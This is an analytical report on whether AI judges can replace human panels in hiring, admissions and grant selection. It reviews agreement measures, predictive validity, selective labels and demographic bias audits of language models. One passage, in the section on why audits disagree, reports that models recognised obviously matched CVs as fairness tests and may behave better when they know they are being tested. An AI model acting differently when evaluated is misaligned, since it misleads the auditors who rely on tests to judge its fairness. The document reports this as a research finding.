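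Neither test means much if people barely agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, an AI judge that scored at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so they recommend using their test only when agreement is at least 0.2. *Silicon Reviewers*, by Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj, reports a kappa of around 0.17 for agreement between peer reviewers. A funder whose reviewers agree this little should improve its criteria or train its reviewers before testing whether an AI judge can replace them.

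Lopsided scores cause a different problem, because an AI judge can match people's scores by usually giving the most common one. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, people gave summaries the top mark for consistency 89% of the time, and a small model passed on this criterion largely because it did the same. An AI judge could likewise do well by rejecting nearly every applicant if the human panel did so too. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives more weight to rare scores, and an institution that accepts 5% of its applicants would need to use it.

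### Agreement for different reasons

Two judges can give similar scores while responding to different things. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliability, whether a measurement gives consistent results, from validity, whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. The paper argues that researchers have relied on correlations with human scores without checking which aspects of human judgement the AI judges are following. If applicants with good ideas also tend to write well, an AI judge that scores only the writing will often agree with a panel that scores the ideas.

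For a single batch of past applications, it is reasonable to accept a correct ranking even if the AI judge reached it by scoring the writing rather than the ideas. But its past agreement with the panel would be little guide to its future scores if the link between ideas and writing weakened, for instance because every applicant started using the same writing tool. Its mistakes would also keep affecting the same kind of applicant, such as one with an excellent idea and clumsy prose. The Swedish and EPSRC results suggest that this is a real risk. An institution can look for it by planting flaws, as Thorne and colleagues did, or by rewriting strong applications in plainer language and checking whether their scores drop.

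### Disagreement near the cut-off

A single agreement figure covers every application, including many that are easy to judge. Suppose that in the fellowship programme with 1,000 applications for 50 places, the panel and the AI judge both reject the same 850 weak applications and accept the same 10 outstanding ones. That leaves 140 applications for 40 places, and the two judges choose only 11 of the same people, about as many as expected by chance. They still agree on 942 of the 1,000 applications, or 94%, but 29 of the panel's 50 winners would not get fellowships under the AI judge. Kappa is 0.39, which is a better indication of this disagreement.

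The UK grant study shows a similar pattern. The model's correlation with individual people fell from 0.19 across all applications to 0.14 among those that reached the panellists, where the choices are hardest. Some of this fall is expected because the weakest applications had already been removed, but an AI judge that helps screen out weak proposals may still be little help in choosing between good ones.

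Panels are inconsistent near the cut-off too. Renganathan and colleagues report that different reviewers would reverse a quarter of funding decisions. Sandström and Thelwall therefore suggest that AI scores could break ties, which they think might be quicker than a committee's choice and at least as fair. A lottery would be quicker still and would give each tied applicant the same chance. An AI judge with a slight bias toward a style or topic would turn down the same kind of applicant in every close contest.

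### When panels are wrong together

An AI judge can match a panel closely and still be unfair, because the panel may be unfair. St George's Hospital Medical School in London discovered this in the 1980s. Geoffrey Franglen, a staff member, had written a program to screen applications, based on how the school's selectors made decisions. In trials it agreed with the selectors 90–95% of the time, and by 1982 the school was using it for all initial screening.

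The Commission for Racial Equality, then the UK's watchdog on racial discrimination, investigated after two of the school's doctors raised concerns. It found that the program marked down women and applicants with names that did not seem European. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. The program had copied the selectors' discrimination, and its high rate of agreement with them partly reflected this.

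The program may have been no worse than the people it replaced, and it had the advantage that investigators could find its penalties in its code. But it applied those penalties to every applicant, while individual selectors may have varied. The program's agreement with the selectors had also falsely reassured the school that it was working well.

The Swedish fellowship scores have a similar problem. In 1997, Wennerås and Wold showed that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores from the same panels. An AI judge whose scores correlated perfectly with the panels' scores would have reproduced the disadvantage. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that an AI judge shares with people. Adding more panel members with the same prejudice would only make the biased scores more consistent. Finding such errors requires evidence from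 outside the panel, such as how applicants perform later.

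## How well AI and human scores predict later performance

Later performance lets an institution test its panel as well as its AI judge. It is also the basis of the strongest argument for letting an AI judge decide alone:

1. Selection exists to find the people who will do well.
2. AI scores predict who will do well better than panels do.
3. Letting people adjust the better prediction makes it worse.
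4. The AI judge should therefore decide alone.

If scores are judged by how well they forecast a later outcome, an AI judge could often disagree with a human panel and still be the better judge. This forecasting accuracy is called predictive validity, and researchers usually report it as the correlation between score and outcome. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the score accounts for, so a score with a validity of 0.3 accounts for 9% of it.

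### Formulas against expert judgement

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of forecasting what a person will do. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the information about the person and forms an overall judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the information in the same way for everyone. Meehl found that the formulas generally did at least as well as the experts.

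In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) looked for the same pattern in hiring and university admissions. They pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which a formula and one or more experts predicted the same outcome. They chose comparisons in which the experts had at least as much information as the formula, and often more. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and each outcome.

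| Outcome | Expert judgement | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Career advancement | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Student grades | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The last column adjusts for the fact that a formula fitted to one group usually predicts less well for the next. On this estimate, the formulas lose their advantage for two of the outcomes but never do worse than the experts. Their advantage is large for job performance, where they account for about 19% of the variation and the experts for 8%. Some of the samples are small, and the results for training come from only 188 people. But Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) also call it a robust finding that formulas match or beat overall judgement in selection, and add that institutions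 seldom use formulas.

The experts' main problem seems to be inconsistency. They might weight test results heavily for one candidate and the interview heavily for another, and these adjustments rarely improve the prediction. Kuncel and colleagues describe earlier research in which a formula fitted to an expert's past judgements predicted better than the expert. The formula added no new information, but it applied the expert's usual weights every time.

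Not all of this evidence applies to AI judges. A formula always gives the same score to the same information, while the AI judge that Thorne and colleagues tested gave noticeably different scores when it reread a proposal. The meta-analysis also concerns how to combine information, much of which people had collected. Many of the formulas used scores that human assessors had given for interviews and exercises. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers against set criteria, can be very informative. They may even be the strongest predictor of job performance, according to research by Sackett and colleagues that the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology describes in *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*.

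A panel could therefore follow Meehl's advice without AI by scoring each criterion separately and using a fixed rule to add up the scores. Deciding whether a person or an AI judge should give those scores requires separate evidence.

### The same interviews, scored by recruiters and by AI

The most direct comparison comes from Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. From April 2024 they advertised three real technology jobs in the US and received 3,296 applications. They asked most of the applicants to record answers to five standard questions, such as how they had once handled a change of plan. Four professional recruiters, usually one per interview, watched or listened to 1,019 completed interviews and scored them. An AI judge scored transcripts of the same interviews on the same criteria, without access to voices, faces or CVs. It was a commercial tool from a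 platform that most Fortune 100 companies use.

About a year later, the team found roughly 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn. The next table shows how many percentage points higher an applicant's chance of each outcome was when their score was one standard deviation higher. One standard deviation is about the difference between an average applicant and one who scores better than 84% of the others.

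| Outcome after about 12 months | AI score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 |
| Had found work, if unemployed before | +7.9 | +1.2 |
| Had a senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 |

Avery and colleagues describe the AI scores as generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters' scores, but for new jobs the ratio is slightly less than two when each score is used alone. When both scores are in the same statistical model, the figure is 6.8 points for the AI judge and 0.9 for the recruiters, so the recruiters' scores add almost nothing to the prediction.

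The recruiters' scores had a correlation of 0.66 with each other but only 0.43 with the AI judge's. An employer who used agreement as the test might therefore have concluded that another recruiter would be a better choice than the AI.

The team found three weaknesses in the recruiters' scoring. First, scores varied with the time of day, although the interviews came in random order. They were low in the late morning, rose around midday and rose again in the evening. Scores given later in the day were also less predictive. Second, the recruiters seemed to settle on a view after the first answer. Their scores for that answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, compared with about 0.5 for the AI judge. Third, they used too little of the scale. Nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5, and so many were tied that the top 10% and the top 25% had the same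 cut-off.

An employer could try to correct these habits, for example by having recruiters score everyone's first answer before moving on to the second. It could also use a panel of recruiters, since the study mostly compared the AI judge with one person, but a panel would probably not have closed the gap. The correlation between recruiters was 0.66, so the average of three scores should be about 14% more predictive than one score, which would raise the figure for new jobs from 3.9 points to 4.4. Even a panel of unlimited size would reach only about 4.8, assuming that the view the recruiters share is what predicts success.

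Some of the AI judge's advantage may come from expert judgement, since its developers trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. Like the formula fitted to an expert's past judgements, it may have done better than the recruiters largely by applying human standards more consistently.

### What the career outcomes can and cannot show

Both kinds of score were weak predictors. Applicants one standard deviation above the AI judge's average had about a 51% chance of a new job or role, compared with 37% for those one standard deviation below. For the recruiters' scores, the chances were 48% and 40%. The AI scores accounted for 2% of the variation in who got a new job, and the recruiters' scores for 0.6%. The recruiters' scores were the weaker predictor, but an employer who relied on the AI judge alone would still reject many people who go on to do well.

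The difference between the two is also less certain than it appears from the ratio. The difference is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level for new jobs and finding work, the outcomes the team registered in advance. It is clearer for seniority, which the team did not register in advance.

More fundamentally, the outcomes measure general career success, while an employer wants to know who will do well in the job it is filling. A job change can mean a better position, but it can also follow a dismissal. Getting hired also depends on what other employers think of an applicant. If some of those employers used the same AI tool, its scores would have influenced the hiring decisions they appear to predict.

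In the same study, 85% of applicants who were asked only to confirm their interest did so, but only 40% of those who had to record an interview completed it. Applicants with the best CVs were just as reluctant. The recorded format seems to have put applicants off more than the AI judge did, because telling them that AI would score them lowered completion by only three percentage points, which could be chance. But employers often use recorded interviews and AI scoring together, so they may rank applicants better but lose some of the best ones before the ranking starts.

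The AI judge and the recruiters also chose different people. Men made up 42% of the AI judge's top tenth and 63% of the recruiters', compared with 59% of everyone interviewed. Applicants from underrepresented minorities (mostly Black or Hispanic) made up 42% of the AI judge's top tenth and 30% of the recruiters', compared with 32% of everyone interviewed. The AI scores predicted outcomes about equally well for each group, so there is no sign that the AI judge favoured women or minorities at the expense of accuracy. Anyone testing for adverse impact would also have to consider the lower selection rate for men.

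### Weaker results for essays and CVs

In admissions, AI and human scores seem to predict later performance about equally well. For *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) asked admissions officers to look for seven qualities, such as leadership and perseverance, in 3,131 short application essays. They then trained language models to reproduce the officers' ratings and checked which applicants graduated within six years.

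Lira and colleagues measured prediction by the chance that a randomly chosen graduate scores higher than a randomly chosen non-graduate, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AI scores reached 0.603 and the officers' ratings 0.587, a difference small enough to be chance. The essays may not reveal much more, since a model trained to predict graduation directly from the text reached only 0.626.

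Language models also have trouble comparing similar CVs. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested models on pairs of CVs in which one candidate was better qualified. The models did not always choose the better candidate, and they did worse when the CVs were more alike. Results also varied by model and by job.

Some AI judges, like the St George's program, imitate past decisions rather than predict performance. The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used GRADE, which estimated an applicant's chance of admission from past admissions records, according to *Proactive and reactive engagement of artificial intelligence methods for education*.

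### AI interviews followed by human decisions

Supporters of AI in hiring often cite a much larger experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025). The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, on about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. A computer randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI system that held a spoken conversation, or a choice between the two. The main comparison, between the human and AI groups, covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

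The AI interviews led to better results at each later stage. In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received offers, compared with 8.70% in the human group, an increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least 30 days. These last two figures include people who never got an offer, so much of the increase reflects the extra offers. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to still be there after a month. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.

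This is good evidence for using AI to interview candidates, but not for using it to decide whom to hire. The experiment varied who conducted the interview, but in every group human recruiters reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer. To test an AI judge, the company would have had to randomly assign some hiring decisions to the AI and others to recruiters.

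The AI interviewer's advantage probably came from consistency. It covered more of the required topics, and its interviews contained more of the features that predicted offers when people did the interviewing. Jabarian and Henkel also found that recruiters relied less on interview scores and more on language tests when the AI had done the interview. The gains may therefore have come partly from how recruiters used the information, and might not remain if recruiters were removed.

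### Adding human judgement to an AI score

The third premise is strongest against letting people change a prediction on instinct. Kuncel and colleagues cite research showing that experts' judgements add little or no useful information to what a good formula captures. Studies of managers who overrule test scores examine this practice in real hiring.

Meehl allowed exceptions. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday because he goes every week. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But experts tend to find such exceptions too often. An institution could ask reviewers to write down the fact that justifies each change to a formula's score, then check later whether the changes helped. Kuncel and colleagues similarly suggest that experts make only limited adjustments and record their reasons.

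A fixed rule can also combine the human score with the AI score. This need not make the prediction worse, because the rule can give the human score little or no weight if it predicts poorly. Weighting the two scores equally can make it worse, however. In the study by Avery and colleagues, the AI score's correlation with getting a new job was about 0.14 and the recruiters' was about 0.08. A simple average of the two would have a correlation of about 0.13, slightly worse than the AI score alone. For the UKRI applications that Thelwall and colleagues studied, an average would probably predict better than the AI score alone, since the AI judge there was closer to a weak extra reviewer. An institution can't know which case applies to it until it has compared both scores with outcomes.

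### Outcomes that nobody sees

Comparing scores with outcomes is difficult because an institution usually sees outcomes only for the people it accepted. This is called the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome used to train or test a model. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants and its panel hires 200 of them. The employer then scores all the old applications with an AI judge and marks the top 200 as high scorers. It has performance records only for the high scorers the panel also hired.

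| Panel's decision | AI score | Applicants | Would do well | Share | Can the employer see this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | High | 120 | 96 | 80% | Yes |
| Hired | Low | 80 | 40 | 50% | Yes |
| Rejected | High | 80 | 24 | 30% | No |
| Rejected | Low | 720 | 144 | 20% | No |

Of the 200 people the panel hired, 136 (68%) do well. The success rate is 80% among those the AI judge scored high and 50% among those it scored low. If the employer hired the AI judge's top 200 instead, only 120 (60%) would do well, so the AI judge would be worse than the panel. The employer might wrongly expect a success rate of 80%, because that is the rate it sees among its high-scoring staff.

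The error arises because the panel had already removed the high scorers who were likely to fail. The panel may have noticed something in an interview that the AI judge did not have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) identifies this as an extra complication in comparing algorithms with human decision-makers, who may have acted on information missing from the records.

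The problem is smaller when both judges see the same material. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied how a large US company chose applicants to interview for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. Its recruiters had seen little beyond the CVs, so the researchers used the results of similar applicants who got interviews to estimate how rejected applicants would have done. By this estimate, the company would have hired 32% of the applicants that a conventional AI judge selected for interview, compared with 10% of those the recruiters selected.

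Li and colleagues also checked whether recruiters had used information that was not in the records. The company had assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If the strict recruiters had used extra information to pick the best people, the applicants they chose should have done better at interview. They did not, which makes the estimate more credible. However, the outcome measured was whether the company hired the applicant, which other people at the company decided. The researchers had performance ratings for only a small group of employees, although these also favoured the AI judge.

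A more direct remedy for selective labels is to accept some borderline applicants at random and see how they do. In the invented example, the employer could hire 20 of the 80 high scorers whom the panel wanted to reject, and about six would do well. With so small a sample, the true rate for this group could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%, but that range is narrow enough to rule out 80%. If these 20 took the places of low scorers whom the panel wanted to hire, the employer would expect about four fewer good hires, a modest loss for learning that it should not replace its panel.

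Even with random acceptance, the employer would learn nothing about the 720 applicants whom both judges rejected, and the method would be reckless for jobs in which a poor choice could endanger people. An employer can limit the loss from a mistake to an hour, instead of a salary, by accepting people at random only for interviews.

An AI judge that learns only from past successes has little evidence about people the company seldom interviewed, and it will never get any if it keeps rejecting them. Li and colleagues tested one that gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were most uncertain, then learned from the results. The company would have hired an estimated 27% of the applicants it selected, compared with 32% for a conventional AI judge and 10% for the recruiters. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3% of its selections, compared with 4.2% of the conventional AI judge's and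 9.4% of the recruiters'.

Avery and colleagues largely avoided selective labels by following applicants' careers wherever they worked, but the outcome they measured is a poor guide to performance in any one job. Employers have to choose between the same two kinds of measure, because they can see general success for almost all applicants but performance in their own jobs only for the people they hire.

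### Success in admissions and grants

The first premise, that selection exists to find people who will do well, fits some kinds of selection better than others. A company hiring for customer service can say fairly clearly what it wants and observe much of it within months. Universities and research funders have a harder time saying what "doing well" means.

A university might not want an AI judge that predicts graduation as accurately as possible, even though graduation is an obvious outcome to use. In the data that Lira and colleagues used, the odds of graduating were about a third higher for students with two college-educated parents than for students with none, after allowing for essay scores and several other characteristics. An AI judge could improve its predictions by favouring applicants with college-educated parents. A university that wants to admit the students who would gain most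 from a place would consider this a fault.

How much better a formula does than people also depends on the outcome being predicted. In the meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues, formulas predicted grades much better than experts did, but predicted a mixture of faculty evaluations, exam performance and degree completion only about as well. A university should therefore choose its outcomes before it compares the judges, and report the results for each outcome separately.

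The outcome for a rejected grant applicant may not exist, because a project without funding may never happen. A rejected job applicant usually works somewhere else. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that exist only if the institution accepts the person.

Winning a grant also helps to produce the success that a funder would measure. The money pays for staff and equipment, and winning may make the next grant easier to get. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) criticises predictive models that ignore how past decisions affect outcomes. If a funder trained an AI judge on the publications of past winners, the AI might learn to pick researchers who would have published a great deal anyway. If the funder awarded some borderline grants by lottery, it could compare the later work of winners and losers who had equal chances of winning.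 The comparison would show how much difference the grant made, at least for applicants near the cut-off.

The funder would still need a measure of good research. Publications and citations are easy to count, but they take years to accumulate and tend to be higher for popular topics. It might be better to have experts assess the finished work without knowing how the original proposal scored. A human panel would then be the standard again, but a better-informed one because it would judge results instead of plans. An AI judge might predict that panel's verdict better than the original reviewers did, which would count in its favour.

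Other parts of a funding decision, such as the balance of topics in CRANE's call, are not forecasts, so no later result could prove that the panel should have funded one more project on robot security and one fewer on hospital systems. Defenders of the AI judge can reply that people should set the priorities in advance and leave the AI to apply them. That is reasonable for priorities a funder can write down, such as extra points for early-career researchers. It works less well when the right balance depends on which proposals arrive, or when the funder realises from a proposal that its priorities were wrong.

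## Equal treatment of applicants from different groups

An AI judge that predicts performance well on average can still be unfair to some groups of applicants. "Fair" has at least three meanings here:

- Identical treatment means that an application gets the same score whoever sent it.
- Equal selection rates mean that the institution accepts similar shares of each group.
- Equal prediction means that a given score indicates the same chance of success in every group.

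An AI judge's scores can predict performance equally well for two groups and still lead to different selection rates. Suppose 200 people apply for 80 places, half from group A and half from group B, and the AI judge gives each a high or a low score. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would do well, so the scores predict equally well. But 50 people in group A and 30 in group B get high scores, so giving the places to the high scorers would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

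| Institution's choice | Accepted from A | Of these, would do well | Accepted from B | Of these, would do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every high scorer | 50 | 40 (80%) | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Accept 40 from each group | 40 | 32 (80%) | 40 | 26 (65%) |

To take 40 people from each group, the institution must turn away ten high scorers from group A and accept ten low scorers from group B. An AI judge could get the same result by adjusting the scores of these 20 people, but high scorers in group A would then have an 80% chance of success, compared with 65% in group B. The AI judge would also no longer treat applicants identically, because the same application could score high from one group and low from the other.

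The two standards conflict because 50 people in group A would do well but only 38 in group B would. If the numbers were equal, the judge could meet both. The gap may come from earlier disadvantages, such as worse schools, or from how the institution measures success. If managers underrate staff from group B, an AI judge that accurately predicts the managers' ratings will underrate applicants from group B too.

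Some fairness tests compare AI scores with human scores rather than with later outcomes. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* proposes that AI scores be accurate enough for every group, about equally accurate across groups, and not consistently higher or lower than human scores for any group. Lira and colleagues report that their models reproduced human ratings of admissions essays across demographic subgroups. Neither check would detect a prejudice that the human raters share, like the one at St George's.

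### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

Adverse impact is a markedly lower selection rate for one group than for another. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against job discrimination, uses the four-fifths rule as a rough test. The agency divides the lower selection rate by the higher one and treats a result below 0.8 as a warning. In the example, accepting every high scorer gives 30% / 50% = 0.6, which fails the test even though the scores predict equally well for both groups. The AI judge in the study by Avery and colleagues would also fail, because it selected men for its top tenth at about half the rate of women.

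The four-fifths rule, which flags a group whose acceptance rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, does not account for sample size. If an employer accepts six of 20 men and four of 20 women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.67, which fails, but accepting one more woman would raise it to 0.83, which passes. Even if every applicant had the same 25% chance of acceptance, two groups of 20 would fail by luck about two times in three. A small employer with a real bias can also pass by luck. In large samples, a difference that is clearly not due to chance can still pass. For example, accepting 1,000 of 10,000 men and 850 of 10,000 women gives a ratio of 0.85. An employer should therefore report a margin of error as well as the ratio.

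In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues calculated the ratio of pass rates between groups for 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas, whom GPT-3.5 had scored from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants when the pass mark was 5, but White applicants passed more often when it was 4, and the groups were about equal when it was 3. Even with 801 people, the estimates were imprecise. The ratio also cannot show whether a judge is biased or the applicants differ in their qualifications, so the researchers then used a method that holds qualifications constant.

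### The same CV under different names

In a correspondence experiment, researchers submit matching applications under different identities. Kline, Rose and Walters did this with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, and found that employers contacted applicants with typically Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with typically White names.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 language models would offer fictitious candidates a phone interview for real jobs, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points.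 GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear preference by race or sex.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable differences in how five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, treated applicants from different groups. In 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage, the models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored about 0.05 points higher than those with White names on a five-point scale, and their shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

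Both audits used short, plain instructions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested instructions more like an employer's. With plain instructions and a warning not to discriminate, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no bias. Adding Meta's name, job location and a description of its culture led the models to select Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap, but telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 percentage points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

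Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either. Aggarwal and colleagues at Purdue expect written reasons to make biased scores easier for a reviewer to notice. That may work for crude bias, but a reviewer who sees one plausible explanation at a time cannot tell that the same CV would have received a different decision under another name.

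### Why the audits disagree

The age of the models explains some of the disagreement, but what the models are asked to do also matters. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions that varied by sex and by racial or ethnic group. Every model, including GPT-4o-mini, gave men higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025), GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured women when choosing between a man and a woman with the same qualifications.

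The two studies also signalled sex differently. Keita and colleagues gave women descriptions such as "understanding" and men descriptions such as "technical", because real applications often differ in this way. When they gave both sexes identical descriptions on 300 CVs, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from the descriptions. In tests of six open-weight models, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that job adverts stressing traits such as assertiveness lowered women's scores, so an AI judge's fairness to women could vary between vacancies.

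Forcing a model to choose makes small preferences look large. A model that slightly prefers women might give them an extra 0.05 points when it scores each CV separately, but choose the woman nearly every time if it must pick one of two equal candidates. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, the models tied every set of identical applications.

Forced comparisons also reveal preferences unrelated to race or sex. *Fragile preferences* reports that Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64% of 128 trials, and that the order of the CVs generally mattered more than sex or name. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any effect of race or sex. An institution can easily deal with these problems by removing names and shuffling the order of candidates.

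Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what a request containing four identical applications was for, and the models identified it as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the applications varied in quality, as they would in real use. An audit with obviously matched CVs may therefore make a model look fairer than it is.

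### Disability, age and dialect

Kamruzzaman and Kim also had five small models choose between three candidates who were identical except that one declared a disability, one declared none and one declined to answer. In about 102,000 trials, all five models chose the candidate who declared no disability most often. The reason given in one response was that the candidate had built a career "without needing accommodations". Employers often collect this information to monitor diversity, and they can avoid the problem by not giving it to the AI judge.

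The evidence on age is weaker. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organisations benefit more from hiring older or younger workers, and nine leaned towards older workers. This does not show how the models would score a CV with a graduation date from the 1980s.

Dialect produced the largest differences. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on short texts with changed names, and separately on 15 self-introductions, each written with the same content in standard American English and African American English.

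| Change to the text | Judgement | Average change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black name instead of White name | Hireable | +3.1 points |
| Black name instead of White name | Self-disciplined | −6.0 points |
| African American English instead of standard English | Hireable | −30.5 points |
| African American English instead of standard English | Professional in tone | −77.4 points |

The results for names show that bias can depend on the criterion. An AI judge that scored self-discipline would tend to mark down applicants with Black names, even if the same model favoured them when asked for an overall verdict. Telling the model about the dialect may not help, since *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that this often made the bias worse.

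Some jobs require standard English, so an employer could argue that the two versions of an introduction are not the same application. It could score standard English as a separate criterion for those jobs only. Otherwise, an applicant for a warehouse job might lose points on every criterion for not using standard English, even though the job does not require it.

### Admissions essays and non-native English

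Unfair treatment is harder to identify in an English test, because the judge is supposed to measure language. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a version of Gemma 3 27B on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test used in university admissions. Human raters had placed the essays in three bands. Within each band, the model gave speakers of four European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points more, on a five-point scale, than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It moved 48% of the top-band essays by Japanese speakers down to the middle band, compared with 14% of those by German speakers.

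Gayed gives two possible explanations. The German speakers' essays in the top band, which covers scores from 4 to 5, may have been better than the Japanese speakers'. Or the model may penalise sentence structures and typical errors more than the scoring rules require. People could help settle this by rescoring the essays on a finer scale without knowing the writers' first languages. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) gives some reason to suspect bias, because scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when the model correctly identified them as non-native.

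Admissions essays still reflect applicants' backgrounds after names are removed. *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* (2021) examined 60,000 undergraduate applications and found that both what applicants wrote about and how they wrote it were linked to family income. Models can favour poorer applicants. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on 30,000 invented profiles. At the same level of academic performance, the odds of admission were 1.9 to 5.9 times as high for applicants who qualified for a fee waiver, a sign of low income. Some universities would welcome such a preference, but they should set its size themselves.

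How an AI judge trained on past admissions treats a group can also depend on which year's decisions it was trained on. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) compared two such models at a selective college. One gave modestly higher scores than the other to underrepresented minorities and to applicants who would be the first in their families to attend college. Admission results did not differ detectably for any group, but human reviewers made those decisions. If the AI judge had decided alone, the different scores could have changed who got in.

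### Whether a biased AI judge is easier to correct

Supporters of AI judges argue that their bias is easier to find and fix than a panel's. Researchers can give a model the same CV under 12 identities thousands of times, while a panel would soon notice the repetition. If they find a bias, the developer can change the model for every future applicant. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 studies in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination by human employers had changed little over time. The audit by Gao and colleagues found that the preference for White names had disappeared from the models within about a year.

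Karvonen and Marks also showed that it is possible to correct a model directly. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers compared the average vectors for texts about Black and White people to find the direction, u, in which they differed. They then adjusted each vector v as the model read a CV:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far the vector lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The adjustment moves every candidate to the midpoint along that direction and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex. In four open-weight models, this reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college affiliation, which removing names would not hide. But the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1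 to 3.7 points. Also, an institution that uses a commercial model through a supplier usually cannot make such changes itself.

Opponents reply that a biased AI judge affects every applicant in the group it marks down. If two of an employer's ten recruiters mark down non-native speakers, most of those applicants will be assessed by one of the other eight, but an AI judge with the same bias would mark down all of them. This makes it more important to test the AI judge before using it, but does not show that the recruiters are fairer. If the two recruiters each deducted five times as many points as the AI judge, the average penalty would be the same.

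Correcting one kind of bias can leave others in place. Törnberg suggests that developers may have concentrated on names because bias against names is easy to test for. In his study, an audit that changed only applicants' names would have found that the models slightly favoured Black applicants, but would have missed a penalty for African American English that was about ten times as large. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models had less bias by race and sex but were still biased by educational background.

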